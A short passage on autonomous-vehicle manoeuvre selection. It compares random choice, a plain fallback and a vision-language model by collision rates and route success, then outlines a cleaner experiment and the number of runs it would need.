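A further test varied how the system chose a manoeuvre. Random choice led to 0.210 collisions per route, four times as many as the plain fallback. Letting a vision-language model choose reduced this to 0.125, and 77.0% of routes succeeded, compared with 73.0% for random choice and 74.0% for the fallback. Having more reactions available did harm when the system chose badly, as it did for the car in the worked example that relied on a mediocre error type classifier. However, the vision-language model based its choice on the scene, not on a diagnosed type of error.

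A cleaner comparison would keep the perception software fixed and change only whether the reaction policy receives the error type. It would have to include ordinary traffic, with cars following behind, so that needless braking could cause collisions. Distinguishing a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 runs of each version. Nascimento and colleagues ran eight times that many on one laptop, but their simulator was much simpler than a test of real vision software would need.
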